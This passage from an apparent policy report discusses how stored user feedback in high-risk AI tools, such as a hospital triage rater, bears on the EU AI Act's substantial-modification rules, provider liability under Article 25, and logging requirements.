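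There is little official guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft guidelines, but these concern high-risk classification and transparency. CERRE recommends that the future guidelines cover changes outside the model, such as revised instructions and additional data sources. In its example, a personnel department that adjusts a recruitment tool's scoring weights on a settings page may change the tool's risks without changing its code or training data. Stored feedback raises the same problem, because the settings change every time somebody adds a lesson.

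The maker can't describe future lessons in advance, but it could specify which kinds of lesson the tool may accept and how to test them. For example, a lesson that raises some patients' urgency ratings might take effect after passing an automatic test, while one that lowers them would also need a senior clinician's approval. The automatic test would still have to limit how many patients the lesson affects, because rating too many as urgent delays treatment for those who really are. It is unclear whether assessors would accept such a plan as "pre-determined".

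Stored feedback could also shift legal responsibility. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that let its nurses store corrections that the maker had not planned for might take over the maker's legal duties without realising it. The maker would no longer be the provider of the modified system, but it would have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

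Logs also need more detail, because two hospitals could run the same version of the tool with different stored lessons and get different ratings for the same patient. For anyone to explain a bad rating, the log would have to record which lessons the tool retrieved for that patient and their wording at the time.
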